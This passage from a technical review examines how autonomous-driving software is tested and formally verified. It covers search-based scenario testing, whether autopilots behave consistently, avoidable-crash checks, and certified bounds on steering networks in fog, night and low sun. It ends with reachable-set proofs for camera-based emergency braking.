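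At 14 m/s and 75 degrees, the search tried 36 of the 96 points, and all of them failed. If the search had drawn those points at random, the tester could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most 8% of runs there were acceptable. The actual figure was 12.5%, so treating the points as a random sample would have understated the share of acceptable runs. The same mistake could hide danger in a policy that usually passes, because the small groups of points that the search missed would then be failures, perhaps in partial fog between clear air and dense fog.

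A badly designed score can also lead a search to the wrong place. The simulator's built-in score allowed a heading error of up to 25 degrees and kept measuring after the manoeuvre had ended. By that score, the best combination was 18 m/s with 105 degrees, with 54.2% success. No run at that combination passed the stricter test, because the car typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and only drifted round to 180 afterwards.

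### Whether a run covers the states it passes through

Li and colleagues call a policy determinate if starting it from any state on a path it has driven leads to the same path from there on. Suppose a car with a determinate policy brakes from 30 m/s (108 km/h) and stops in time. It passes through 27.5 m/s (99 km/h) on the way, so it would also stop in time if it started at 27.5 m/s with the room it had left at that moment. A car that always braked at the same constant rate would be determinate, because its remaining stopping distance would depend only on its current speed.

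Eight openly available autopilots were tested in simulation. Four are modular, with separate software for perceiving, planning and controlling, and four are end-to-end learned systems. Only one of the eight had determinate braking. Apollo took 26.0 m more to stop when it started at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. Autoware took 22.1 m more. Constant braking at 9 m/s² from 27.5 m/s takes 42 m, so these differences could easily determine whether the car hits something.

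Part of the explanation may be that Li and colleagues describe the car's state by its position and speed, but not its current deceleration. A car that has slowed from 30 m/s (108 km/h) is already braking when it reaches 27.5 m/s (99 km/h), while a car that starts at 27.5 m/s still has to begin braking. A 0.95 s delay in braking would account for Apollo's extra 26 m. Whatever the cause, a successful test at 108 km/h doesn't replace one at 99 km/h, which supports FMVSS 127's practice of letting testers choose any speed in a range.

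Apollo and Autoware are both modular, so this problem can occur without learned driving. None of the eight was determinate when accelerating. The autopilot supplied with CARLA, also modular, crossed a junction safely after starting at 5 m/s. When a second test started 2.7 m further along the same path, at the speed the car had reached there in the first test, the car accelerated more gently and hit an approaching car.

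Li and colleagues also checked for what they call rationality: a system that passes a hard test also passes easier ones. NHTSA relied on a similar assumption about light when it took 0.2 lux as the worst case. In Li and colleagues' tests, the harder ones had other vehicles closer to the car. The last column of the table shows how often each autopilot crashed or otherwise drove unsafely in an easier test after passing a harder one. Each figure is the autopilot's highest rate across four traffic situations.

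| Autopilot | Design | Determinate braking | Failures in easier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | No | 3.9% |
| Autoware | Modular | No | None |
| CARLA | Modular | No | None |
| LGSVL | Modular | Yes | None |
| InterFuser | End-to-end learned | No | 3.8% |
| MILE | End-to-end learned | No | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | End-to-end learned | No | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | End-to-end learned | No | 4.9% |

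All four learned systems failed easier tests, and so did one of the four modular systems. If design made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in fourteen. These are research systems in simulators, and production cars may behave better. Still, the results are a good reason to check the worst-case assumption for each system before relying on that assumption to skip the easier tests.

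Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to be determinate and rational from the start. A planner can be determinate if it computes each next state only from the current state of the car and its surroundings. Li and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end learned system.

### Failures that no driver could avoid

A search can easily find a crash if it can make another car swerve into the one under test. Li and colleagues cite a manual review that found other vehicles at fault in 151 of 192 accidents generated by a tool called AV-Fuzzer. Other vehicles were also at fault in all 1,109 accidents generated by a method that placed cars at random and moved them at constant speed. Raw accident counts like these greatly exaggerate how often the tested system is at fault. But the other 41 AV-Fuzzer accidents still need explaining, because one realistic,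 avoidable crash is enough to reveal a fault.

One remedy is to make the other vehicles obey traffic law and require the tested car to yield to them. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) check directly whether the car could have avoided the crash. Their tool, *OnCue*, adds a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle to real traffic recordings, hidden at first behind other traffic or an obstacle. It then tries up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres, starting when the hazard comes into view. If any of them is safe, the crash was avoidable.

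In 56 tests, a planner called PDM-Closed crashed when the hazard was hidden but not when the planner could detect it from the start. In 35 of these crashes, a safe manoeuvre was still available after the hazard appeared, so poor visibility alone does not seem to explain them.

The check for a safe manoeuvre uses everyone's future movements, which a real car doesn't know, so it can overstate how many tests a real car could pass. Delaying the response makes the comparison fairer. Of the 484 tests with a safe manoeuvre, 378 still had one when the response started half a second late. The recorded traffic also can't react, and in 124 of 644 tests the added road user ran into another road user.

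Ma and colleagues also varied the time between the hazard's appearance and the expected collision. Lengthening it from 1 s to 3 s cut PDM-Closed's collision rate with cyclists from 59.1% to 5.5%. But in 29 situations, a learned planner, LatentDriver, avoided the cyclist with 1 s to react and crashed with 3 s. It was usually further ahead in the 1 s versions and seems to have passed before the cyclist arrived, while in the 3 s versions it typically didn't brake. The cyclist's speed also changed between versions, so the tests differed in more than the time to react. Still, a planner that avoided the crash by luck would have passed the 1 s test.

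When searching over light and weather, testers can prevent many unrealistic failures by using only measured light and rainfall levels. They still need to check that the simulated images resemble what a camera records at those levels.

### Scenarios from regulations and traffic videos

Language models can now write test scenarios from the text of a regulation. In *Think Inside the Chunk*, Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds the relevant paragraphs and tables of UN Regulation 152 and passes them to a language model. They compared the generated scenarios with 59 they had extracted by hand. For tests with a stationary car, GPT-4o scored 77 out of 100 with this system and 22 without the regulation's text. For pedestrian tests, it scored 100 in both cases.

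Zolfaghari and colleagues say their system should extract the regulation's scenarios and not invent new ones, so a speed that isn't in the regulation counts as an error. Wrong speeds and confusion between loaded and unloaded cars were common mistakes. A system like this can save engineers work and help them avoid overlooking a required test, but passing its scenarios adds no evidence about safety at dusk or in rain if the regulation doesn't cover those conditions.

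Recordings of real traffic can add situations that a regulation leaves out, but few contain a dangerous encounter. Ma and colleagues replayed 33,648 recordings unchanged and found only three suitable conflicts with a hidden vehicle. They then created 13,572 such conflicts by adding vehicles to the recordings.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use *Video2Track* to recreate real encounters on a test track. A language model that can interpret video identifies the type of road, each vehicle's manoeuvre and which vehicle goes first. The software finds a matching place on the track and plans a route for each vehicle. During the test, a computer-controlled car keeps adjusting its speed in response to the car under test, so that it reaches the point where their paths cross a chosen time before or after that car. On a simulated road network, 78.6% of the generated scenarios had both the right road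 layout and the right manoeuvres, compared with 46.4% for an earlier tool.

On the track, Tian and colleagues reproduced a car cutting in and a left turn across oncoming traffic, neither of which is among the track tests in FMVSS 127. For the left turn, they set time gaps of 2, 3, 4 and 5 s and achieved averages of 2.24, 3.19, 3.54 and 5.09 s over five runs each. They could also change which car went first. These tests widen the range of traffic situations and timings, including gaps that weren't in the original video. Tian and colleagues didn't report varying the light or the weather, so a tester would have to repeat the encounters at dusk and on a wet track to cover those conditions.

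## Proving what a steering network does between two captured conditions

Formal verification can sometimes rule out failures that a search or a random sample might miss. It takes a mathematically described set of inputs and computes a certified bound, a range that the network's output provably cannot leave for any input in the set. If every value in that range is safe, nobody needs to run the inputs one by one.

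Ghalan and colleagues applied this method to steering. They captured images of the same stretch of road in clear weather and again in fog, at night or in low sun, then bounded the network's steering for every blend of the two images. The verdict matched how the simulated car drove in ten of twelve cases, though some of those matches are less convincing than they look.

### Two roads and four networks

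The two roads are a highway, driven in both directions, and a 2.3 km loop of a main city road with tighter bends. For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network only on clear conditions and another on clear, fog, night and low-sun conditions.

Verification takes longer for larger networks, but small networks are hard to train to drive well. Ghalan and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" network, trained smaller "students" to copy it, and verified only the students. Size here means the number of ReLUs, units that leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The highway students have 5,152 ReLUs (clear-trained) and 15,456 (mixed-trained). The arterial students needed 50,944 and 101,888, so the largest is nearly as big as its teacher, which has about 107,000.

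Each case combines one network, one road and one condition. The car drove three laps per case and failed if it left its lane. Before verification, each network had to drive cleanly in every condition it had trained on. The mixed-trained networks therefore had to drive cleanly to be included, so only the clear-trained networks could fail, and only in fog, at night or in low sun.

### Blending two images

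At each point on the route, the simulator supplied a clear image and a second image from exactly the same camera position. The blend of the two is

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{condition}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

where $s$ is the strength. If a pixel has brightness 0.6 in the clear image and 0.8 in fog, its brightness at $s = 0.25$ is 0.65.

The blend leaves the verifier with a single unknown. Verifiers more often let every pixel value vary separately by a small amount, which gives 7,056 unknowns for a colour image of 84 by 28 pixels. A set wide enough to reach from the day image to the night image would also contain countless noise patterns that no camera could record.

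Ghalan and colleagues first tried other ways to describe fog. The standard fog formula reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Real photographs of the same places in good and bad weather didn't isolate the effect of weather, because they came from separate drives with different viewpoints and traffic. The researchers left out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element.

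### Bound propagation by hand

A network with one ReLU is enough to show how the calculation works. Suppose it computes a steering error $y$ from the strength $s$:

$$h = \max(0,\; 2s - 1), \qquad y = s - h$$

The error is 0 at $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, so testing only the two captured images would miss the error of 0.5 at $s = 0.5$.

The crudest bound comes from bounding $s$ and $h$ separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ must lie between −1 and 1. This is true but far too wide, because it does not account for $s$ and $h$ rising together.

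CROWN, the method that Ghalan and colleagues used, keeps track of that link. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, one never below the ReLU's output and one never above it. Here the ReLU's input runs from −1 to 1. The upper line joins the outputs at those two ends, which gives $h \le s$, and the lower line can be $h \ge 0$. Substituting both into $y = s - h$ gives

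$$0 \le y \le s \le 1$$

The bound is now 0 to 1, while the true range is 0 to 0.5. A bound of this kind always contains the true range but can be wider than it. If the tolerance were 0.6, the network would be safe but would not get a certificate.

Splitting the range of $s$ at 0.5 solves this. Below 0.5, the ReLU's input is never positive, so $h = 0$ and $y = s$. Above 0.5, the input is never negative, so $h = 2s - 1$ and $y = 1 - s$. Each half gives bounds of 0 to 0.5 on $y$, which is the true range.

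A cut will rarely fall exactly where a ReLU switches on. With three equal pieces, the switch lies in the middle one, between 1/3 and 2/3, and the upper bound is 0.67. With 16 pieces, even if the switch fell in the middle of one, the bound would be only 1/32, or about 0.03, too high. The lines enclose a ReLU more closely over a shorter range, so the worst of the 16 bounds is tighter than a single bound over the whole range and still covers every strength. Ghalan and colleagues used 16 pieces at every point on both roads. When they tried four, one case came out at 1.07 times the tolerance.

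In a larger network, CROWN works backwards from the output to the input. At each ReLU it picks the upper or the lower line, depending on whether that unit pushes the output up or down. The bounds get looser with each layer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) works through an example with four ReLUs, where the true output range is −33 to 18.9 and the crude method gives −56 to 32.

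Accepting somewhat looser bounds makes verification faster. Zhang, Weng and colleagues could bound a network of over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core, when an exact method could need several hours for 300 units. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) extended CROWN to networks of any structure. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition of an annual contest, in which eight teams entered their tools.

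*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every point on a straight line between two inputs at which a ReLU switches on or off. The output changes linearly between those points, so running the network at them gives its output along the whole line. This often took seconds for networks of more than 60,000 units. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the method revealed a stretch of strong left turns that evenly spaced samples had missed within a region of weak ones. The blends of two images lie on such lines and the students use only ReLUs, so the method could probably replace the 16 bounds with the exact steering curve.

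### From lane width to a steering tolerance

A bound on steering means little without a limit to compare it with. The lanes are 3.500 m wide and the simulated car is 2.164 m wide, so a centred car has

$$\frac{3.500 - 2.164}{2} = 0.668 \text{ m}$$

to spare on each side. Suppose the steering is wrong by a constant small angle $\Delta\delta$. A car with speed $v$ and wheelbase $L$ then turns away from its proper heading at a rate of $v\,\Delta\delta/L$, so after $t$ seconds its heading is wrong by $v\,\Delta\delta\,t/L$. Multiplying by $v$ gives the sideways speed, and adding that up over $T$ seconds gives the sideways drift:

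$$y(T) = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

Setting the drift equal to 0.668 m, with $v$ = 8.94 m/s, $L$ = 3.005 m and $T$ = 1.85 s, gives

$$\Delta\delta = \frac{2 \times 3.005 \times 0.668}{8.94^2 \times 1.85^2} \approx 0.0147 \text{ radians} \approx 0.84°$$

The network expresses steering as a fraction of its 70° limit, and 0.84/70 is 0.0120. That is the tolerance.

The lane, the car and the speed are known, but the 1.85 s horizon is an estimate of how long a steering error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted it to the highway, using the steering bias at which laps there began to fail, and kept it unchanged for the arterial. The agreement between calculation and driving on the highway therefore partly reflects the fitting, and the arterial is the more independent test. The highway verdicts do, however, stay the same when the horizon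 varies within a range whose upper limit is 1.7 times its lower limit.

### From one image to a whole lap

The study compares the tolerance with the average steering deviation over the lap. At each of 133 points on the arterial, about 14 m apart, the calculation bounds how far the blend moves the network's steering from its steering on the clear image. It then averages these deviations, so a brief deviation to the left cancels one to the right. Ghalan and colleagues first tried using the worst single image, but that test rejected networks that drove cleanly.

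Each point may have its own strength, so the fog may be thin at one point and thick at the next. A certificate requires the average to stay within tolerance for every possible assignment of strengths. Ten strengths at each of 133 points make $10^{133}$ combinations, which Ghalan and colleagues call impossible to drive or sample.

Nobody could drive them all, but sampling them is much easier than this number suggests. The average simply adds up separate contributions, so its largest value combines the worst strength at each point:

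$$\max \bar\Delta = \frac{1}{133}\sum_{p=1}^{133} \max_{s}\, \Delta_p(s)$$

Running the network 1,330 times, at ten strengths for each of 133 points, finds the worst of all $10^{133}$ combinations. The advantage of the bound over this sampling is that it also covers the strengths between the ten samples. Computing the bound takes a few minutes per case on one graphics processor, about as long as driving the case in simulation.

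### How the certificates compared with the driving

The table shows both results, with the car's greatest distance from the middle of the lane in brackets. "Refused" means the network didn't get a certificate. The clear column has no certificates because the calculation measures deviations from the clear image, which are zero there.

| Road and training | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
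| Highway, clear only | Passed (0.28 m) | Passed (0.40 m), certified | Failed, refused | Failed, refused |
| Highway, mixed | Passed (0.12 m) | Passed (0.11 m), certified | Passed (0.26 m), certified | Passed (0.16 m), certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Passed (0.42 m) | Failed, refused | Failed, refused | Failed, refused |
| Arterial, mixed | Passed (0.40 m) | Passed (0.59 m), refused | Passed (0.30 m), refused | Passed (0.67 m), certified |

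All five lane departures occurred in cases where the network was refused a certificate. Erring towards refusal is safer, since a needless refusal only requires further testing.

It is still modest evidence, because someone who knew only the training data could have done nearly as well. The rule "a network fails in any condition it didn't train on" is right in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception is the highway network trained in clear conditions, which stayed in its lane in fog. The calculation got that case right, but that was on the road where Ghalan and colleagues had fitted the horizon.

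The certificates are also a poor guide to how much room the car had left. The mixed-trained arterial network got a certificate in low sun, although it used the whole 0.67 m margin, to the nearest centimetre. At night it strayed only 0.30 m, less than in clear conditions, but did not get one.

The table is strong evidence for the mixed training set over the clear one, since networks trained on the mixed set drove cleanly in every condition on both roads. Those networks were also two or three times larger than the clear-trained ones, and their developers kept training them until they passed. Still, size alone seems unlikely to explain how they learned to drive in the dark.

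### Worst cases between the captured images

The clear-trained arterial network's steering bias peaked below full strength. The table gives the bias as a multiple of the tolerance, with strength held constant along the route.

| Condition | Bias at full strength | Largest bias | Strength at the largest bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | 0.60 |

Testing only the clear and full-strength images would have shown both conditions within tolerance and missed the worse performance in between, so performance is not always worst at the extremes. On the highway, however, neither network did worse at any intermediate strength than at full strength.

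The low-sun result is clear because 1.87 is far above the limit, but the fog result, 1.01, depends on the fitted horizon $T$. The tolerance varies with the inverse square of $T$, so shortening the horizon from 1.85 s to 1.83 s would raise the tolerance by 2% and bring the fog result under the limit.

### Why the car left its lane

The clear-trained car left the arterial lane on every attempted lap in fog and in low sun. The intermediate worst cases can't explain this by themselves, although Ghalan and colleagues write that they do. The simulator drew full fog and full low sun on those laps, so the strength was 1, where the computed bias was well within tolerance. The refusals were correct, but they were caused by the biases at strengths of 0.41 and 0.60, where nobody drove the car.

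The highway seems to be a third example. The clear-trained car also failed there in low sun, but its computed bias went outside the tolerance only when the strength varied along the road.

The criterion must therefore leave out something that mattered at full strength. This may be the car's starting position. The tolerance assumes the car is otherwise perfectly centred and allows the disturbance the whole 0.668 m, but this network already strayed up to 0.42 m in clear conditions. Full fog, with a bias of 0.69, would add 0.46 m of drift over 1.85 s, bringing the total to 0.88 m, well outside the lane. For low sun the total is 0.66 m, almost exactly the whole margin. The two errors need not occur at the same place or in the same direction, so this shows only that the failures are possible under the study's own formula.

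The averaging could also hide a failure. If the steering were wrong by three times the tolerance at two neighbouring points and correct everywhere else, the car would leave its lane within a couple of seconds, but the average over 133 points would rise by only 0.045 times the tolerance. A network that steered too far left in left-hand bends and too far right in right-hand bends could have an average error near zero. Averaging over a few seconds at a time would be closer to what the tolerance describes, but it would need images from more points.

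The 1.85 s horizon may be too short for the arterial. If steering errors lasted 2.2 s there, a bias of 0.69 would use up the margin in fog. In low sun, errors would have to last about 3 s to use up the margin.

Finally, the calculation uses images from fixed points on the route, so it leaves out how errors compound once a car begins to drift. The clear-trained network had learned to recover from drift only in clear conditions.

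Recordings of the failed laps could help decide between these explanations by showing whether the steering error was large and brief or small and persistent. Testing the intermediate prediction would require driving at the intermediate strengths, for example by rendering the clear and foggy views from the car's current position at every step and feeding the network a blend of the two. Ghalan and colleagues plan more closed-loop tests at these strengths.

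### A blend is not thinner fog

Even a failure at $s = 0.41$ would not prove that the network fails in moderate fog. Real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones, whereas a blend mixes the same share of the foggy image into every pixel.

The standard fog formula shows how much a blended image can differ from one of thinner fog. Blending an image of fog dense enough to cut visibility to about 50 m with the clear image, at a strength of 0.41, leaves an object 10 m away with 82% of its contrast. Thinner fog that had the same effect at 10 m would leave an object at 100 m with 13% of its contrast, but the blend leaves it with 59%, so the far end of the road is still visible. A network that steers by distant lane markings could therefore behave quite differently on the two images.

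The blend for low sun is also inaccurate because real shadows move and lengthen as the sun sinks, while the blend only fades one set of shadows into another. Night may be the best match. Light from different sources adds up, so a dimmed day image plus a headlamp image is roughly what a camera would record at dusk with the headlamps on. But cameras usually compress bright values, so even here a strength of 0.5 doesn't correspond to half the daylight.

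The certificates are proofs about the network's steering on blends of the two captured images. They would cover real fog of every density only if each foggy image were one of these blends, or close enough to one that the steering barely changed. Rendering fog at several intermediate densities and comparing the network's steering on those images with its steering on the blends would show how much the steering differs.

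### Clean drives without a certificate

The mixed-trained arterial network drove cleanly in fog and at night but got no certificate for either, because the proof allows the strength of the condition to differ at every point. Suppose the steering bias at point A is +1.5 at half strength and −0.5 at full strength, while at point B it is −0.5 at half strength and +1.5 at full strength. The average bias over a lap is +0.5 if the strength stays at half or at full throughout, but +1.5 if it is half at A and full at B.

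In the study, using the same strength along the whole route never took this network outside the tolerance, but choosing the strength point by point took it to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. These figures come from the network's actual outputs for particular lists of blends, so a tighter bound would not have produced a certificate.

Whether the refusals matter depends on how conditions vary along a real road. Fog is often patchy, and a car at night passes in and out of the light of street lamps. But in the refused profiles, the strength at each of 133 points is chosen so that every error pushes the car the same way, and weather is unlikely to vary like that. A criterion that limited how much the strength could change over 14 m would be more realistic, and the network might pass it.

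### From the highway to the arterial

The method worked on both roads with the same formula, horizon and number of pieces, but the results differed. The clear-trained network handled fog on the highway but not on the arterial, and the worst fog strength moved from the end of the range to the middle.

Ghalan and colleagues attribute the difference between the arterial and highway results to the roads themselves, after ruling out other explanations. Smaller networks had wider fog bounds, so the arterial networks' larger size doesn't explain the difference. Capturing the arterial at the highway's image resolution didn't bring the fog bound within tolerance. Retraining with other seeds didn't help, and even the teacher used 70–77% of the margin in fog. The arterial is straight for about three quarters of its length, against about half for the highway, but its tightest bends have a radius of 22–27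 m, compared with 45–63 m.

Road geometry is a plausible cause. A bend with a 22 m radius, as on the arterial, needs a steering angle of about 7.8°, and one with a 45 m radius needs about 3.8°. The 0.84° tolerance is 11% of the first angle and 22% of the second, so the network has to be twice as precise, relative to the turn, on the arterial. But the two simulated roads also differ in scenery, markings and shadows. Until someone isolates the effect of the bends by changing only their radius on a single road, a certificate for one road is not evidence about another.

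### Earlier proofs over brightness, contrast and haze

An earlier paper, *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019), verified image classifiers against changes in light instead of small pixel noise. It wrote changes in brightness, contrast, hue and similar properties as an extra layer in front of the classifier. The input to the combined network is then the size of the change, so an ordinary verifier can handle it.

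For one traffic-sign network, the best pixel-by-pixel method proved the answer safe for lightness changes of up to 0.005 on average, on a scale where 1 turns the image white. The extra layer raised this limit to 0.134, and cutting the range into pieces raised it to 0.332. A search found the first actual errors at about 0.365, so the proof covered most of the range below that point.

Mohapatra and colleagues also showed why blends suit this kind of verifier. Whenever one pass of the calculation proves a set of images safe, it also proves every blend of those images safe. For a change such as rotation, the blends include double images that no rotation produces. Having to prove those safe too makes the task needlessly hard, and simply cutting the range of rotations into pieces would have required about 40,000 of them. A straight line between two images already contains every blend of the images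 on it, so 16 pieces can be enough.

In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) modelled haze by blending images of traffic signs towards one uniform colour, and acknowledged that realistic haze needs a more complex model. On one image, two of their networks tolerated equally small pixel changes, but one withstood twice as much haze as the other, so robustness to pixel changes was a poor guide to robustness to haze. Two of their networks also classified one sign correctly in any amount of haze, but they gave the same answer for a blank square of the haze colour, so that answer was a default guess and not evidence of robustness.

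In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) used the same line from a clear image to a foggy one, but to repair a digit classifier whose accuracy fog had cut from 96.5% to 20%. Their method changes the network's weights until it provably classifies every image on chosen lines correctly. A developer could in principle repair a steering network between its captured conditions in the same way.

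All these classifiers give one label per image. Ghalan and colleagues' main addition was a way to turn bounds on single images into a limit on how far a car drifts, though the limit needs more work.

### Proofs about image-based steering

Proving properties of driving networks is hard partly because scenes are difficult to describe mathematically. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) examined a network from Audi that computes the car's next waypoint, but could not prove that the network would never suggest going straight when the road bends right. The paper's possible explanation is that the network's last layers, which the attempted proof relied on, no longer held enough information about the bend.

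In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) trained a variational autoencoder on simulated road images and kept the decoder, which generates an image from eight numbers. They connected the decoder to a steering network, so they could verify the combined network over eight inputs instead of 5,120 pixels. For each kind of turn, they marked out a region of the eight-number space and checked whether the steering stayed in the right range throughout it. Nearly every check took under a second. Checks run directly on pixels took roughly ten times as long.

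Two steering networks followed all five rules on unaltered images. Parameshwaran and Wang then varied the brightness or added motion blur, and the networks passed 45 of 50 checks. The smaller network, NvidiaNet, broke a rule about moderate right turns even when brightness varied only between 80% and 120%. The larger one, ResNet18, passed every brightness check up to a range of 60–140%. At 50–150% it broke two rules, including the most basic one, which is never to steer left when the image shows a right turn.

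Image brightness varies only threefold across the 50–150% range, which includes no headlamp beams or glare. The proofs also cover only images that the autoencoder can generate. They apply to real camera images only if reconstructing an image with the autoencoder hardly changes the steering, and Parameshwaran and Wang aimed to keep that change near 1%.

The autoencoder covers a continuous variety of road scenes, while the blend starts from exact images but needs a pair for every point on the route. The steering rules, however, are much looser than Ghalan and colleagues' tolerance of 0.0120. One rule accepts any value from 0.1 to 0.4, so a network could satisfy it in every image and still leave the lane. That range is 25 times as wide as the tolerance if both studies use the simulator's standard steering scale.

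Developers can also build such rules into training. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) explored this for a small navigation network in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, using a technique that turns a logical rule into a penalty for breaking it. The penalty makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out, so the trained network still has to be checked with a verifier.

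In their proofs, Parameshwaran and Wang treat each image separately and do not model the car's motion. They plan to add a vehicle model so that the verifier can track how one steering command affects the next image.

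## Proofs about complete braking systems

Ghalan and colleagues' steering proofs leave out how the car's commands change its next camera image. To prove that a car stops in time, a verifier has to follow the whole loop. The camera records an image, a network estimates the distance to the obstacle, a controller sets the brakes, and the car's distance and speed change before the camera records the next image.

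### Reachable sets

The state of a braking car is its distance $d$ from the obstacle and its speed $v$. The reachable set after $k$ steps contains every state the car could be in by then. If $R_0$ is the set of starting states and $E$ the set of possible perception errors, then

$$R_{k+1} = \{\text{next}(x, e) : x \in R_k,\ e \in E\}$$

The car is provably safe if it has stopped in every state of some reachable set, and no earlier set contains a collision.

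Suppose a car is 20 m from an obstacle and moving at 10 m/s. Every half second it estimates the distance, with an error of up to 2 m, and decelerates at $14 - 0.5\hat{d}$ m/s², where $\hat{d}$ is the estimate. The brakes can decelerate the car by at most 8 m/s². In each step, the distance falls by $0.5v$, where $v$ is the speed, and the speed falls by half the deceleration.

- Step 1: the estimate is between 18 and 22 m, so the deceleration is between 3 and 5 m/s². The car ends up exactly 15 m away, at 7.5 to 8.5 m/s.
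- Step 2: the estimate is between 13 and 17 m, so the deceleration is between 5.5 and 7.5 m/s². The car ends up 10.75 to 11.25 m away, at 3.75 to 5.75 m/s.

Two more steps of the same arithmetic show that the car always stops with at least 6.8 m to spare.

The ranges in step 2 include states that can't happen. A car that is 10.75 m away must have been travelling at 8.5 m/s after the first step, so it can't have slowed below 4.75 m/s, but the ranges also allow 3.75 m/s at that distance. Half of the combinations they allow are impossible. Over many steps these impossible states accumulate, and the computed set may include a crash that could never occur, in which case the proof fails even though the car is safe.

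### Why the camera is the obstacle

The example assumed that the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 2 m. Justifying such a figure is the hard part. The braking car's motion follows known equations and the network's weights are known, but there is no formula for all the images a camera could record of a stopped car 5 m ahead. Those images vary with the stopped car's paint, the background and the weather.

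In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) replaced the camera with a learned image generator, an approach that other researchers had developed for a taxiing aircraft. Their generator, a generative adversarial network (GAN), turns a distance and a few random numbers into an image. The verifier then only has to consider the images that the generator can produce for a distance of 5 m. The generator, the distance network, the controller and the equations of motion together form one large network that turns the current state into the next one, so bound propagation can compute a range for the next state.

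A successful proof shows that the car never hits the obstacle from the stated starting states, for any image the generator can produce. It covers a real camera only if someone also shows that real images lead to the same braking. So far, researchers have only measured this match on sample images, not proved it.

### The emergency-braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues based a benchmark on the braking system that Cai and Koutsoukos had tested in simulated rain. The car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s (108 km/h) and must stop before reaching it. The controller receives the true speed and a distance estimated from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and sets the brakes 20 times a second. A grid divides the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and a cell counts as safe only if every state in it is safe.

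Cai and colleagues first computed, one step at a time, the states a car could reach, and rounded each result up to whole cells. This did not prove any car safe, even one almost 60 m from the obstacle and moving at less than 0.3 m/s. Such a car moves at most 1.5 cm per step, but if it starts at the edge of its cell, it can enter the next one, and the rounding then counts that whole cell as reachable. The computed set reaches the obstacle after about a hundred steps.

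Combining three steps into one network before rounding proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found crashes in another 3,463, and the remaining 3,868 were open, meaning neither proved safe nor found to crash. When the controller set the brakes 5 times a second, the share of open cells fell from 39% to 3.5% because the car moved further between roundings. The car also crashed from slightly more cells at that rate. Open cells therefore result from the method's limitations and don't indicate danger.

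### Results from 2026

Branch-and-bound verification splits a problem it can't decide into smaller ones and bounds each separately. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied it to the 3,868 open cells. In 120 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), they proved 1,116 cells safe and left 2,752 open.

They didn't need to analyse the network for 1,105 of those 1,116 cells. The benchmark car slows at about 2.5 m/s² even when the brake command is zero, so from some states it stops in time whatever the network does. By the stopping-distance formula, this is true of about 3,775 of the 10,000 cells. The 1,105 cells and the 2,669 that Cai and colleagues proved add up to 3,774, so it seems that every cell proved in 2024 at 20 commands a second was one where the car would have stopped in time without braking. The benchmark's 2.5 m/s² is also generous, since AAA's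 Tesla slowed at no more than 0.2 g, or 2 m/s², when its driver lifted off the accelerator.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the same three researchers then determined whether every cell was safe. They first simulated each cell to look for crashes. For cells where they found none, they computed reachable sets forwards from the start, splitting cells where the bounds were too loose. They also worked backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one. If the car's reachable set at some step contains none of those states, the car is safe.

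They also attempted a colour version of the benchmark, for which nobody had published a proof at 20 commands a second. They replaced its GAN, which was too large to verify, and used a simpler distance network than the original. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 cells still open in this version, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

| | Proved safe | Proved safe where the car has to brake | Found to crash | Open | GPU-hours |
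|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, greyscale | 2,669 | 0 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| *Closing the Loop*, greyscale | 3,785 | 11 | 3,463 | 2,752 | 120 more |
| *Stochastic World Models*, greyscale | 6,536 | 2,762 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| *Stochastic World Models*, colour | 4,677 | 903 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The second column of results leaves out the 3,774 cells where the car stops without braking, assuming that the colour proof includes them all.

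Most of the crashes are also due to physics, since about 3,300 cells contain a state from which even full braking would come too late. That leaves roughly 2,900 cells in which the outcome depends on the network. The greyscale results settle all of these. The colour results settle over 80% of all the cells, but only a little over a third of these 2,900.

### How much the light varies in these proofs

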